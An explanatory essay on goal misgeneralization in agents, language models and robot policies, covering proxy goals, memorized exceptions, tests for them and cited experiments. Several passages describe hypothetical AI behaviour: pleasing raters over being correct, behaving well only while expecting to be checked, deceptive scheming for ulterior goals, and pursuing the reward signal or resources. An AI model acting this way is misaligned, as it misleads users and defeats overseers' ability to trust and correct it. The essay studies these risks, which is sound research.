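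Delayed rewards make memorizing harder, because the agent may need to memorize a whole route through an unusual level, while a classifier needs to memorize only one label. They can also favour a proxy goal that the agent reaches sooner or more often than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it did not need. They suggest that it learned to collect keys partly because keys gave it more frequent feedback than chests.

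The last difficulty is that nobody can observe a goal directly. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how well an agent's path is explained by pursuit of some reward function and by a fixed set of responses. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent with a goal. For a policy that had memorized one route and moved randomly elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. They concede that the method requires a prior over possible goals, which is hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

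An agent that follows a proxy and has memorized the exceptions would be harder to classify. Its behaviour in training fits the intended goal perfectly, so any method based only on training episodes will attribute the intended goal to it. There may also be no single goal to find. The coin-game agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the second component's estimate was highest just before the wall.

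Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a stricter definition, under which a system has a goal only if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which plans lead to them, and consistently chooses plans that lead to the outcomes it favours. A memorized response to one situation would not count. They also allow a system to have several goals that together determine what it does in new situations, much as a classifier can use both the bird and the background.

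The match is closest for a language model that gives one answer and receives one rating, because the reward comes immediately and a memorized response is a single output.

### When the count favours the intended goal

Sagawa and colleagues explained the classifier results by counting the examples a model would have to memorize under each rule. For goals, the same count often favours the intended one. If the reward is always correct and the agent can see the cheese clearly, "go to the cheese" is right in every training maze, so the agent has nothing to memorize. With "go to the corner", it would have to memorize every maze in which that rule misses the cheese.

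In the artificial data of Sagawa and colleagues, the core feature was noisy but as easy to learn as the spurious one. Goals may differ both in how easy they are to learn and in how many cases they leave to memorize, so it helps to write the two costs separately. Let $c$ be what it costs the learner to represent a rule, $n$ the number of training cases the rule gets wrong, and $m$ the cost of memorizing one case. On this account, training favours the proxy when

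$$c_{\text{proxy}} + m\,n_{\text{proxy}} \;<\; c_{\text{intended}} + m\,n_{\text{intended}}.$$

In a linear classifier, the cost is the squared norm of the weights. There is no established equivalent for agents, so the inequality is only a way of keeping track of the considerations. If the intended goal leaves nothing to memorize, it becomes

$$m\,n_{\text{proxy}} < c_{\text{intended}} - c_{\text{proxy}}.$$

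Representing the proxy and memorizing its exceptions then has to be easier, in total, than representing the intended goal. This is possible, since the classifier in the linear task of Puli and colleagues relied on a spurious feature that was much easier to use, even though the core feature was perfectly reliable. An agent might similarly find a position in the maze easier to represent than an object that can appear anywhere.

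The proxy can also gain an advantage if the agent has trouble perceiving the intended goal. A mouse that sometimes mistakes a yellow stone for cheese will make errors while pursuing the right goal, and it has to memorize the mazes where it makes them. Wrong rewards also increase the number of mazes it has to memorize, because the intended goal then conflicts with some of the training signal.

### A worked example with rated answers

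Suppose raters mark 100,000 answers as good or bad, and a language model learns from the marks what kind of answer to give. (All figures here are invented.) The model could aim to be correct or to please the raters. The two goals imply the same mark for 96,500 answers and different marks for the other 3,500, which include polished answers that are wrong and unwelcome ones that are right. The raters check 500 of the 3,500 carefully and mark them by correctness, but mark the other 3,000 by what pleases them.

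A model that aims to be correct has to memorize the 3,000 marks it disagrees with. A model that aims to please the rater has to memorize only 500, one-sixth as many.

Now suppose that the raters make the same number of errors, but at random, by pressing the wrong button on 3,000 of the 100,000 answers. About 2,895 errors fall on answers where the goals agree, and both kinds of model have to memorize those. The other 105 fall among the 3,500 answers where the goals disagree, and the raters mark the remaining 3,395 by correctness. The correct model still has to memorize 3,000 marks, but the pleasing model now has to memorize 2,895 + 3,395 = 6,290, so the preference reverses in favor of the correct model.

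| How the raters marked the answers | Left to memorize if the model aims to be correct | Left to memorize if it aims to please | Count favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 disagreements by what pleased, 500 by correctness | 3,000 | 500 | Pleasing |
| By correctness, with 3,000 random errors | 3,000 | 6,290 | Correctness |
| All by correctness | 0 | 3,500 | Correctness |
| All by correctness, but the model misjudges what is correct 5% of the time | 5,000 | 3,500 | Pleasing |

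In the first three rows, only the disagreements affect which goal the marks favour, because errors elsewhere add equally to both totals. The preference changes when the raters mark half of the disagreements, 1,750, by what pleased them. The marks are 97% accurate in each of the first two rows, so overall accuracy does not show which goal they favour. A developer would need to sample answers on which the goals disagree and check which goal the marks follow.

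Random errors can still do some harm if the details that let a model memorize them are strong, as in Bayat and colleagues' regression task.

The first row is partly a case of reward misspecification. On 3,000 answers, the raters reward the model for pleasing them, so a model that learns to please them is following its reward. The other 500 answers can lead the same model to goal misgeneralization. If it memorizes them, it will still aim to please on a new answer of the same kind, and a careful rater who marks by correctness will give it a low mark. Correcting the 3,000 marks would remove the misspecification and also make pleasing the rater a less likely goal, because the count would then favour correctness, as in the third row. The model might still learn to please if that goal were much easier to represent.

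In the last row, no marks are wrong. Whether an answer will please is easier for the model to predict than whether it is correct, so the proxy leaves less to memorize, provided the model always predicts correctly what will please. This case most resembles the noisy core feature in the artificial data of Sagawa and colleagues. It is plausible for difficult questions, where a confident tone is easier to recognize than a sound argument.

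The count leaves out rules that combine the intended goal with the proxy. Suppose the 500 carefully checked answers were all about arithmetic. The model could learn to give correct answers in arithmetic and pleasing answers on everything else, and it would have no exceptions to memorize. It would do well on new arithmetic questions while pursuing the proxy on every other subject.

### A test for memorizing, neglecting and learning the rule

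The test uses situations in which a proxy and the intended goal lead to different outcomes, and compares the system's success on those it trained on with its success on new ones. It is best prepared before training. The developers list the proxies they consider plausible, collect such situations for each proxy, and randomly hold some out of training. After training, they run the system on both sets under the same conditions and score it by the intended goal.

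If the system succeeded in 98% of the old situations and 10% of the fresh ones, that would indicate memorizing. Rates of 12% and 10% would indicate neglect, and 97% and 95% would indicate that the system has learned a rule that agrees with the intended goal in both sets. These figures are also invented, and real results will often fall in between. With 80% and 50%, for example, the system neglects about 20% of the exceptions and memorizes about 30%, and what it has learned about the remaining 50% carries over to fresh situations.

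Two further measurements make the result easier to interpret. One is how often a system that ignored the intended goal would succeed by accident. If a mouse heading for the corner runs into the cheese 10% of the time, 10% success on fresh mazes is no evidence that the mouse has learned anything about cheese. The other is whether the system still acts competently when it fails. If a mouse gets stuck behind a wall, we can't tell from the test what its goal is.

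A fairly small set of new situations can show whether a system has learned the rule or only memorized. If it succeeds in 5 of 50, its true success rate is probably between 3% and 22%, far below 95%. Detecting smaller differences, such as whether a system neglects 20% or 30% of the exceptions, takes many more situations.

Bayat and colleagues estimated scores for the Waterbirds photographs based on a similar comparison, made for one training example at a time. Retraining a large model once for every example would take too much computation, so they used an approximation called TRAK. An agent's developers could instead withhold a batch of distinguishing situations from one training run and include it in another. The difference in success on that batch would show how much the agent gains from training on those particular situations.

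#### Near-duplicates

Memorizing can look like learning the rule when a new situation closely resembles one from training. A model that has memorized the mark for one question may give the right answer to a reworded version but fail on every other question of that kind. A maze with the same walls in a new colour poses the same problem.

In small environments, training may leave no new situations to test on. The grid world of Elliott and colleagues has 121 possible positions for the cheese and 14,520 combinations of cheese and starting position, and a long training run can cover all of them. To test for memorization there, researchers would have to keep cheese out of whole regions of the grid during training.

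A good precaution is to withhold entire families of situations from training, such as all the questions on one subject, and measure how success changes with distance from the nearest training example. Success should fall quickly with distance if the system has memorized, but hold up for as long as the system remains capable if it has learned the rule. New situations can also be so unfamiliar that a system with the right goal fails because it doesn't understand them, and its scores then look like those of a system that memorized.

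#### Proxies nobody thought of

The test can detect a proxy only if the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior in the fresh situations. Suppose a language model answers correctly even when a wrong answer would be more pleasing. It might be aiming at correctness or repeating what standard textbooks say. These goals lead to different answers only where the textbooks are wrong, so if the test has no such questions, a model with either goal would get the same high score. A high score on fresh situations is good evidence that the system isn't following the proxy being tested, but only weak evidence that it has the intended goal.

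Researchers can look for exceptions without naming a proxy first. Bayat and colleagues use a method called XRM, which trains two networks on random halves of the data and encourages each to rely on whatever biased cue it finds. Examples that one network learned from but the other gets wrong are likely exceptions. Researchers can then check what these examples have in common. The method can't reveal a proxy that fits every training example, however, because the data would then contain no exceptions to find.

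A capable system may also recognize that it is being tested. Ngo and colleagues describe a possible system that behaves as its supervisors want as long as it expects them to correct it. It would succeed on both old and fresh distinguishing situations, because its behavior depends on whether it thinks anyone is checking. Catching it would require fresh situations that look like ordinary use.

### The argument that training prefers simpler goals

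So far, we have assumed that one goal is simpler to learn than the other. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. They argue that aligned behaviour may depend on many rules, edge cases and moral distinctions, and that a simpler strategy could satisfy most of them. Even if the intended behaviour alone fits the training data best, training might settle on a simpler strategy that fits slightly less well.

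Their argument uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. It considers an idealized Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the network's parameters and updates those probabilities as data arrive. Each solution has a loss $\ell$ and a complexity $\lambda$, called the local learning coefficient. Complexity is low when many nearby parameter settings work about as well. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner prefers the simpler but less accurate solution as long as the number of examples $n$ satisfies

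$$\frac{n}{\log n} \;<\; \frac{\lambda_{\text{complex}}-\lambda_{\text{simple}}}{\ell_{\text{simple}}-\ell_{\text{complex}}}.$$

Suppose the two solutions differ by 10 in complexity and by 0.01 in loss. The learner then selects the simpler one up to about 9,100 examples. If the simpler solution is a proxy goal, its extra loss comes from the situations that distinguish it from the intended goal, so making those situations ten times rarer reduces the difference in loss to 0.001. The learner then selects the proxy up to about 117,000 examples, nearly thirteen times as many.

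Elliott and colleagues extended this theory to agents, replacing loss with regret, which is how far an agent's average reward falls short of the best possible. They tested its predictions in the cheese grid world. In one set of 25 runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The agents began by moving up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Next they went to the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on a shortest route there. Finally, they learned to go straight to the cheese. The average complexity estimate rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third, while regret fell sharply at each transition.

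This supports the idea that agents learn simpler goals first. If training had stopped in the second stage, the agent would have sought the corner. But the cheese was placed at random in most episodes, and the agents went on to learn the intended goal. With some settings, they skipped the corner-seeking stage. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a proxy persists when situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare. Elliott and colleagues say the precise relationship between their idealized learner and ordinary training is an open problem.

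The inequality describes neglecting exceptions rather than memorizing them, because the simpler solution fits the training data less well. If a system fits every exception, training loss no longer differs, so the comparison is between the complexity of the intended goal and that of the proxy plus everything the system has memorized. The theory doesn't settle that comparison directly, because it deals with fixed solutions and the amount to memorize grows with the data.

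Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in which training first approached a solution that generalized and later moved to one that memorized. The memorizing solution had the higher complexity estimate, which is consistent with the assumption that each memorized case adds complexity. But the system learned the general rule first, so the simplicity bias initially favoured generalizing.

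### Proxies that reward reinforces across many tasks

Ngo and colleagues expect that, other things being equal, a system is more likely to learn goals that are consistently correlated with reward. They give three ways an unintended goal could have this correlation.

The reward may be wrong in the same way across many tasks. If raters often reward answers because of their own false beliefs, the system may learn to be as convincing as possible. This is the case in the first row of the rated-answers table, repeated across tasks. The paper cites experiments in which larger language models picked up consistently false labels from their prompts and produced more falsehoods, while smaller ones often ignored the labels.

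A system could also learn to pursue the reward signal itself, for instance by maximizing the rating a supervisor records. No training situation can conflict with this goal, because whatever earns reward also satisfies it. Even if developers corrected every rating, they would not create an exception to it.

The last possibility is a spurious correlation in the usual sense. Many real tasks require money, tools or other resources, so training on them may reinforce acquiring resources as a goal. Ngo and colleagues say that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many such correlations but might leave some. This one could survive because gathering resources helps with so many different tasks. The only exceptions would be tasks where gathering more resources made the result worse, and developers would have to include those deliberately.

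Their account explains why some proxies would receive more reinforcement than others, but it doesn't compare those proxies with the intended goal. If the rewards are correct, the intended goal is also perfectly correlated with reward. Whether the system learns a proxy or the intended goal would then depend on the system's own biases.

### Objections about how training chooses between goals

Those biases are largely unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that goal misgeneralization is possible when situations that distinguish the goals are rare, but they do not model which of the possible goals training would favour. Simplicity doesn't settle that question, since it can favour the broader goal that designers want. Ngo and colleagues suggest that "follow instructions" may be easier to represent than "follow instructions in English". They note that InstructGPT, an early instruction-following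 model from OpenAI, learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French.

Even if training does prefer simple goals, the preference may not matter much. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines whether training would produce a deceptive system, which behaves well for the sake of some other long-term goal. It compares this system with one that has learned to refer to the true goal, and finds that simplicity favours the deceptive system only if that reference takes many more bits to specify than a very simple long-term goal. Simplicity here is measured by how much a description of the goal adds to a system that already has a good model of the world. By that measure, predicting text is about as simple as any goal, so simplicity might not count against an aligned model with that goal. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith similarly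 finds the simplicity argument much less persuasive than a counting argument, partly because the benefits of a simpler goal seem small to him.

Carlsmith's counting argument is that many different goals would lead a system to behave well in training for ulterior reasons, and he thinks even a rough sense of their number is cause for alarm. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that such counts are no evidence about which goals training will produce. They argue that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks always fail on new data, because far more of the functions that fit the training examples fail elsewhere than generalize. Defenders of the counting argument answer that researchers had to work out how to prevent that failure, and that nobody has yet done the same for goals.

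The online essay *counting arguments in ai safety* objects that the number of goals depends on how one describes them. It uses Bertrand's paradox, the question of how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. Just as the answer depends on how the chord is chosen, a share of all possible goals is undefined until someone describes how training selects among them.

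One commenter replied that almost any reasonable way of describing the possibilities would give friendly goals a tiny share, unless the description was built to favour them. The essay's author answered with a comparison from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. Yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs, because selection favoured them. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it should carry less weight the further it is from how developers train these systems.

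The objection has less force against the counts in the rated-answers example. The training cases form a definite list, and anyone who applies the two goals to the same marks will get the same numbers. It is still uncertain how hard each goal is to represent and how hard a case is to memorize. Researchers have begun to measure the difficulty of representing goals in small agents, either by estimating complexity, as Elliott and colleagues did, or by offering an agent two objects and seeing which it chooses. For a language model, the difficulty of representing "be correct" and "please the rater" is still a matter of judgement. Comparing old and fresh distinguishing situations doesn't require that judgement, since it measures what the system learned, regardless of why one goal was easier to learn.

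## Estimating how many distinguishing situations an agent needs

An agent can learn from distinguishing situations only if its training contains enough of them. Researchers have measured the share of training levels needed in a few small games, with results from about 1% to about 10%. The share depends on the game, how easily the agent picks up the proxy, and how long training lasts, so a figure from one system is only a rough guide to another.

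### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues took the first such measurement in the coin game. They trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin appeared at a random place instead of at the right-hand end. They then tested every agent on levels where the coin's position was always random.

They measured capability on levels like those from training and goal misgeneralization on the test levels. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels "greatly improved" the agents' goal generalization, and larger shares improved it further. They tested no share between zero and 2%, so a smaller one might have been enough.

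The agents that had never seen a misplaced coin still missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that could not see coins. They had apparently learned a weak attraction to the coin as well as a habit of running right, much as the Waterbirds classifiers made some use of the bird.

In a maze game, the researchers put the cheese somewhere inside a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. Agents trained with a larger region did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

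Part of the explanation may be which proxy the levels contradict. If the region is three squares by three, the cheese is away from the corner square in eight levels out of nine, so most levels contradict "go to the corner square". But "go to the upper right and look for cheese there" succeeds in every level. The share of distinguishing levels therefore depends on the proxy, and a slightly broader proxy may face no exceptions.

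The keys and chests game shows how much a proxy can hurt an agent's performance when conditions change. When keys were plentiful, the agent that had trained with scarce keys routinely collected every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

One training run can also produce two proxies. The coin-game agent has an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. When the agent ran through the permeable wall, the actor was simply going right, while the critic assigned a high value to the wall. Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no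 discernible difference.

Those two proxies lead to the same behaviour when the wall is solid, so ordinary levels cannot distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one. Correcting the actor might therefore take more distinguishing levels than correcting the critic.

### When a proxy counts as near-optimal

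Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out when the rarity of distinguishing levels is enough by itself for a proxy goal to survive training. In their model, a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing with margin $C$. The rest are non-distinguishing, so an agent that pursues the proxy optimally loses no true reward on them. In deployment, the distinguishing share rises to $\beta$. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

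Real training rarely finds the best policy, so the model includes any policy whose average training return is within some slack $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

By Theorem 1, if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training could accept a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment but whose return under the intended goal is more than $\beta C$ below the best achievable.

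The proof constructs such a policy. Let it pursue the proxy in every level, and in each distinguishing level let it do so in a way that loses more than $C$. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, by definition, and it can never lose more than 1 in any level. So

$$\text{training shortfall} \le \alpha \cdot 1 \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{deployment shortfall} > \beta \cdot C.$$

Suppose that 1% of training levels and 95% of deployment levels are distinguishing, with a margin of 0.5. The policy then loses at most 0.01 in training, which is easy to overlook, and more than 0.475 in deployment.

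A policy that loses more than $C$ in every distinguishing level has a training shortfall above $\alpha C$, so it cannot pass training once $\alpha \ge \varepsilon/C$. With a slack $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and a margin $C$ of 0.5, such a policy can pass if the distinguishing share $\alpha$ is 1% or less, and cannot pass if it is 2% or more. Between 1% and 2%, whether it passes depends on how much it loses in each level.

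Anyone who wants to apply the theorem also needs experiments, because nobody knows the slack of a real training run in advance and the theorem doesn't determine which of the acceptable policies a learner will find.

### The share that ordinary training needed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran theirs in three games, each set in a grid of 13 by 13 squares with randomly placed walls.

In one environment, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to go to the dish. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that goes to the dish when the cheese is elsewhere gets no reward. The last environment is a version of keys and chests, in which ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

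The researchers varied the distinguishing share from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Agents trained the ordinary way, by maximizing average return over a fixed mix of levels, pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10% in the corner game and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish game.

The last column of the table converts shares into numbers of levels. For the coin game, it assumes 100,000 training levels, the number Langosco and colleagues used unless they stated otherwise. For the mouse games, it assumes each training batch contained 256 new levels and spent 128 steps on each. A run of 200 million steps then covers about 1.56 million levels, and the keys and chests runs were twice as long.

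| Game | Study | Proxy goal | Share that made the difference | Roughly how many levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Langosco and colleagues | Run to the right | 2%, the smallest tried | 2,000, from a fixed set |
| Cheese on a dish | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Go to the dish | About 1% | 16,000, all new |
| Cheese in the corner | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Go to the corner | About 10% | 160,000, all new |
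| Keys and chests | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Collect keys | About 10% | 310,000, all new |

These counts are slightly too high because some of the levels that the researchers generated to distinguish the goals did not do so. About 7% of the levels generated for this purpose in the corner game, for instance, had walls that cut the mouse off from the cheese, so the mouse could learn nothing there.

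A low score on distinguishing levels could also mean that the agent was bad at the game. To rule this out, the researchers checked two other scores. The first was performance on ordinary levels, where agents did well at every tested share of distinguishing levels in training, except for the keys and chests agents trained only on distinguishing levels. The second scored behaviour in distinguishing levels by the proxy, for example by giving a point for reaching the corner. Where agents scored badly by the intended goal, they scored well by the proxy, so they could find their way around the unusual levels but used that ability to pursue the proxy.

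In keys and chests, the proxy is harder to write down as a score, so the researchers used a rougher measure, the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. A distinguishing level has at most three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

#### Longer training

Longer training can partly make up for the rarity of distinguishing situations. In the dish game, the researchers extended ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When distinguishing situations made up 0.1% of training, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. The extra training helped less at lower shares, and it never matched what most regret-based methods, which seek out levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible score, achieved in 200 million steps.

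Abdel Sadek and colleagues interpret this as the slack $\varepsilon$ shrinking as training continues. The number of distinguishing levels may matter too. By the end of the long run, an agent trained at 0.1% had met about 12,000 of them, not far below the 16,000 that an agent trained at 1% met in the standard run. An agent trained at 0.01% had met only about 1,200. One game can't establish a rule, but someone assessing a system should record the number of distinguishing situations as well as their share.

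#### A more conspicuous proxy

The 1% figure for the dish game depends on how the dish is represented in the agent's input. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. The cheese had one grid and the dish had six identical ones, which the researchers added to make the dish easier to detect. When they cut the dish to a single grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Extra copies made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that seeks the dish.

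The copies only made the proxy more available, as Hermann and colleagues did when they enlarged one of the shapes in their pictures. They added no new information, and the reward and the levels stayed the same. The share of distinguishing situations an agent needs rises with the proxy's availability, so no single percentage is a safe minimum for all systems.

Brown and Young offer a way to estimate availability for goals. They give each feature of an object, such as its colour or shape, a salience that reflects how quickly agents come to value it. The saliences form a matrix $S$, which the researchers fit to the choices of many trained agents. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on a goal object with features $\phi^{(g)}$, the model predicts that it will value another object $\phi'$ at

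$$\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\top}\phi^{(g)}}{\|S^{\top}\phi^{(g)}\|^2},$$

where $1/\tau$ is the value the goal object itself ends up with.

For example, suppose shape has a salience of 2 and colour a salience of 1, with no interaction between them. An agent trained to reach a red cross will value a cross of another colour at $4/5$ of the original and a red object of another shape at $1/5$. Doubling a feature's salience quadruples its weight, so an agent can strongly prefer a feature that is only modestly more salient.

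The agents' choices were orderly enough for such a model to work. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, then for about 90% of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The model also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages after being fitted only to agents trained in one. It does not estimate how many distinguishing levels would reverse a preference, but it could help developers decide which proxies to look for.

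### Why these failures look like neglect

Like the classifier, the agents that fail in the mouse games get good average training scores while following a proxy, but the mechanism appears to be different.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated new levels for every batch of ordinary training. The agent made five passes over its experience from each batch before moving on to other levels. Because walls were scattered at random over 169 squares, a level would almost never recur, so memorizing one would not help the agent.

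The score on new distinguishing levels is also a fair estimate of the score on those in training, because both come from the same generator. An agent that ignored the cheese in the test levels must also have ignored it in training, which is neglect. If distinguishing levels make up 1% of training, this could lower the agent's average return by at most 0.01.

The improvement with longer training fits this reading. An agent that neglects its exceptions still loses reward on them, so training on them keeps moving it towards the intended goal, whereas a classifier that has memorized its exceptions learns almost nothing more from them.

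#### Training on a fixed set of levels

Game-playing agents can memorize what to do when they train on the same levels repeatedly. In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues built a collection of games with generated levels, partly because agents had overfitted to particular environments. Langosco and colleagues, who adapted these games for their own experiments, cite that work for the finding that agents trained without enough variety tend to memorize simple sequences of actions. These sequences work in the training levels but fail when conditions change.

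That history concerns agents that memorize whole levels and then perform poorly in new ones, which is a loss of capability. To show the pattern found in the bird classifiers, an agent would have to train on enough ordinary levels to learn general skills and a proxy goal, and see the few exceptional levels often enough to memorize them.

The coin experiments may have come close to those conditions. With 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, an agent would spend an average of 2,000 steps on each level, probably enough for several attempts. When 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, there would be about 2,000 such levels. The agents could in principle have memorized them, but they did much better on new levels with random coins, so they had learned something general from the exceptions.

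A smaller share of levels with misplaced coins might give a different result. If only 100 of the 100,000 levels had one, an agent might ignore those levels or memorize them. Langosco and colleagues tested goal generalization only on levels with randomly placed coins and did not separately score the exceptional training levels, so their results could not have distinguished these two outcomes.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

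Robot policies are more like the classifiers. Many are *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually train them by repeatedly going through a fixed set of demonstrations, each of which shows the correct movement at every step. A robot can therefore memorize the right behaviour without first having to discover it by chance.

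Recent studies have found many robot policies that rely on proxies. In most of these studies, the training data contained few or no exceptions.

Hiding the information that the intended goal depends on can show how rare exceptions are. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot policy trained on images alone. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that also received instructions. Ignoring instructions therefore lowers the success rate by only about three percentage points, because the scene nearly always reveals the task. In the terms of Theorem 1, training would have to detect this small shortfall.

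When researchers create exceptions, the hidden proxy can turn out to be very strong. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test that recombined positions and colours in ways the robot had not encountered. A policy called GR00T-N1.6 followed instructions about position 100% of the time and instructions about colour 5% of the time. The colour score was far below the 50% expected from guessing because the policy had tied the word "red" to a downward movement, wherever the red object was.

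#### Seeing the object and reaching elsewhere

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six robot policies after swapping the requested object with another. Five almost always reached for the place where the object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the object itself in 42 of 200 attempts.

The researchers then looked inside π0.5 for the cause. The instruction can affect the arm through the image, where the network matches the object's name to what the camera shows, or by a direct route from the instruction to the movement. By a stricter count that excluded lucky reaches, the unaltered policy reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the route through the image cut this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

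So π0.5 had learned both to find the object and to go to its usual place, and the second tendency was usually stronger. In the original scenes both led to the same spot, so good performance there did not reveal the conflict. Even with the direct route blocked, the policy reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues also found that strengthening one route and suppressing the other, without retraining, raised the rate of reaching moved objects from 22.0% to 52.6% in a benchmark test.

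*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which introduced the benchmark for this kind of test, describes such robots as reaching toward memorized locations. "Memorized" has a different sense there, because these robots remember the usual arrangement, which is the proxy itself, whereas the bird classifiers memorized the examples that broke the usual pattern.

#### Which extra demonstrations help

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, traced the problem to how developers assemble robot data. Large collections combine many smaller datasets, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. A policy can learn to recognize the dataset from the camera angle and then perform one of that dataset's tasks.

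They measure how strongly an irrelevant factor $v$, such as the viewpoint, is tied to the task $u$. For two equally large datasets with no viewpoints or tasks in common, the measure is

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{4 + H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)}.$$

Each $H$ is an entropy, which measures in bits how much the task or viewpoint varies within one dataset. If each dataset has a single task and a single viewpoint, all four entropies are zero and $\bar I = 1$, so the viewpoint fully identifies the task. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits and $\bar I$ falls to $1/3$.

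Variety helps only if the factors vary independently. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints in a simulation from 2 to 10 but gave every task its own viewpoint, one policy's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero. The data looked more diverse, but each viewpoint still predicted its task perfectly.

A policy called π0, trained on a real robot arm to handle one object filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B, succeeded only 20% of the time when the viewpoints were swapped. With added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both viewpoints, its success on the original swapped pairs rose to 75%. Its reliance on the viewpoint, as scored by human observers, fell from 0.6 to 0.

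The added demonstrations contradicted the rule "the viewpoint determines the task", but they never showed either original object from the other viewpoint. A policy could have fitted all the data by treating the third object as a special case and following the viewpoint otherwise. Instead, the robot learned to follow instructions more generally. This is encouraging evidence that training on one kind of exception can reduce reliance on a proxy in other cases, although it comes from a small experiment with a pretrained policy.

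#### Exceptions already in the data

The closest robot counterpart to Waterbirds is a bookshelf task in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). The robot has to pull a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book is stacked on top. In the demonstrations, each movement appeared more often with one background colour. Against a white background, the trained robot often pulled horizontally even when this made the upper book fall, and succeeded in 44% of trials. After the researchers identified the demonstrations causing the failures and rebalanced the data, success rose to 84%.

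Here the data contained exceptions, but the robot did not learn the rule from them. The trials used new arrangements of books, so they don't show whether it had ignored the demonstrations of those exceptions or memorized them.

### Does the size of the network matter?

When developers reweighted the data in the classifier experiments, larger networks did worse on rare groups because they could memorize the exceptions. The equivalent experiment for agents would hold the share of distinguishing situations fixed and vary only the size of the network. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such study, but older work may include one.

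The nearest comparison is Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They trained several robot policies on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. The policies were built on different pretrained vision-language models. Their reliance on the viewpoint varied widely, and neither the size nor the general ability of the underlying model predicted it. SmolVLA, which is much smaller than π0 and π0.5, did not follow the viewpoint at all. A policy built on Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average benchmark scores of the models compared, often followed it.

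Avoiding the proxy did not guarantee success. The researchers trained another SmolVLA whose movement-producing part started from random values instead of from earlier robot training. Neither version relied on the viewpoint, but only the one with earlier robot training succeeded at least sometimes at every viewpoint gap tested. Pretraining therefore affected both which cue a policy used and whether it could complete the task.

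We can't tell from these results how size affects memorization, because the models also differed in design and pretraining, and the training data contained no exceptions for a larger network to memorize. A proper test would be to train networks of several widths on the same fixed set of levels, including a few exceptions, and score each network on those exceptions and on new ones. Langosco and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues already have suitable games, but the mouse games would need a fixed set of levels instead of new ones for every batch.

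## Allowing for model size and pretraining

Without an experiment that varies only the size of an agent, the best evidence on size comes from classifiers and language models. That evidence does not support the claim that larger models in general rely more on spurious features. In the 2020 size experiments, larger models did worse on rare groups only under reweighting. In later experiments with ordinary training, increasing size mostly did no harm, and larger pretrained models often did better.

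### Size under ordinary training

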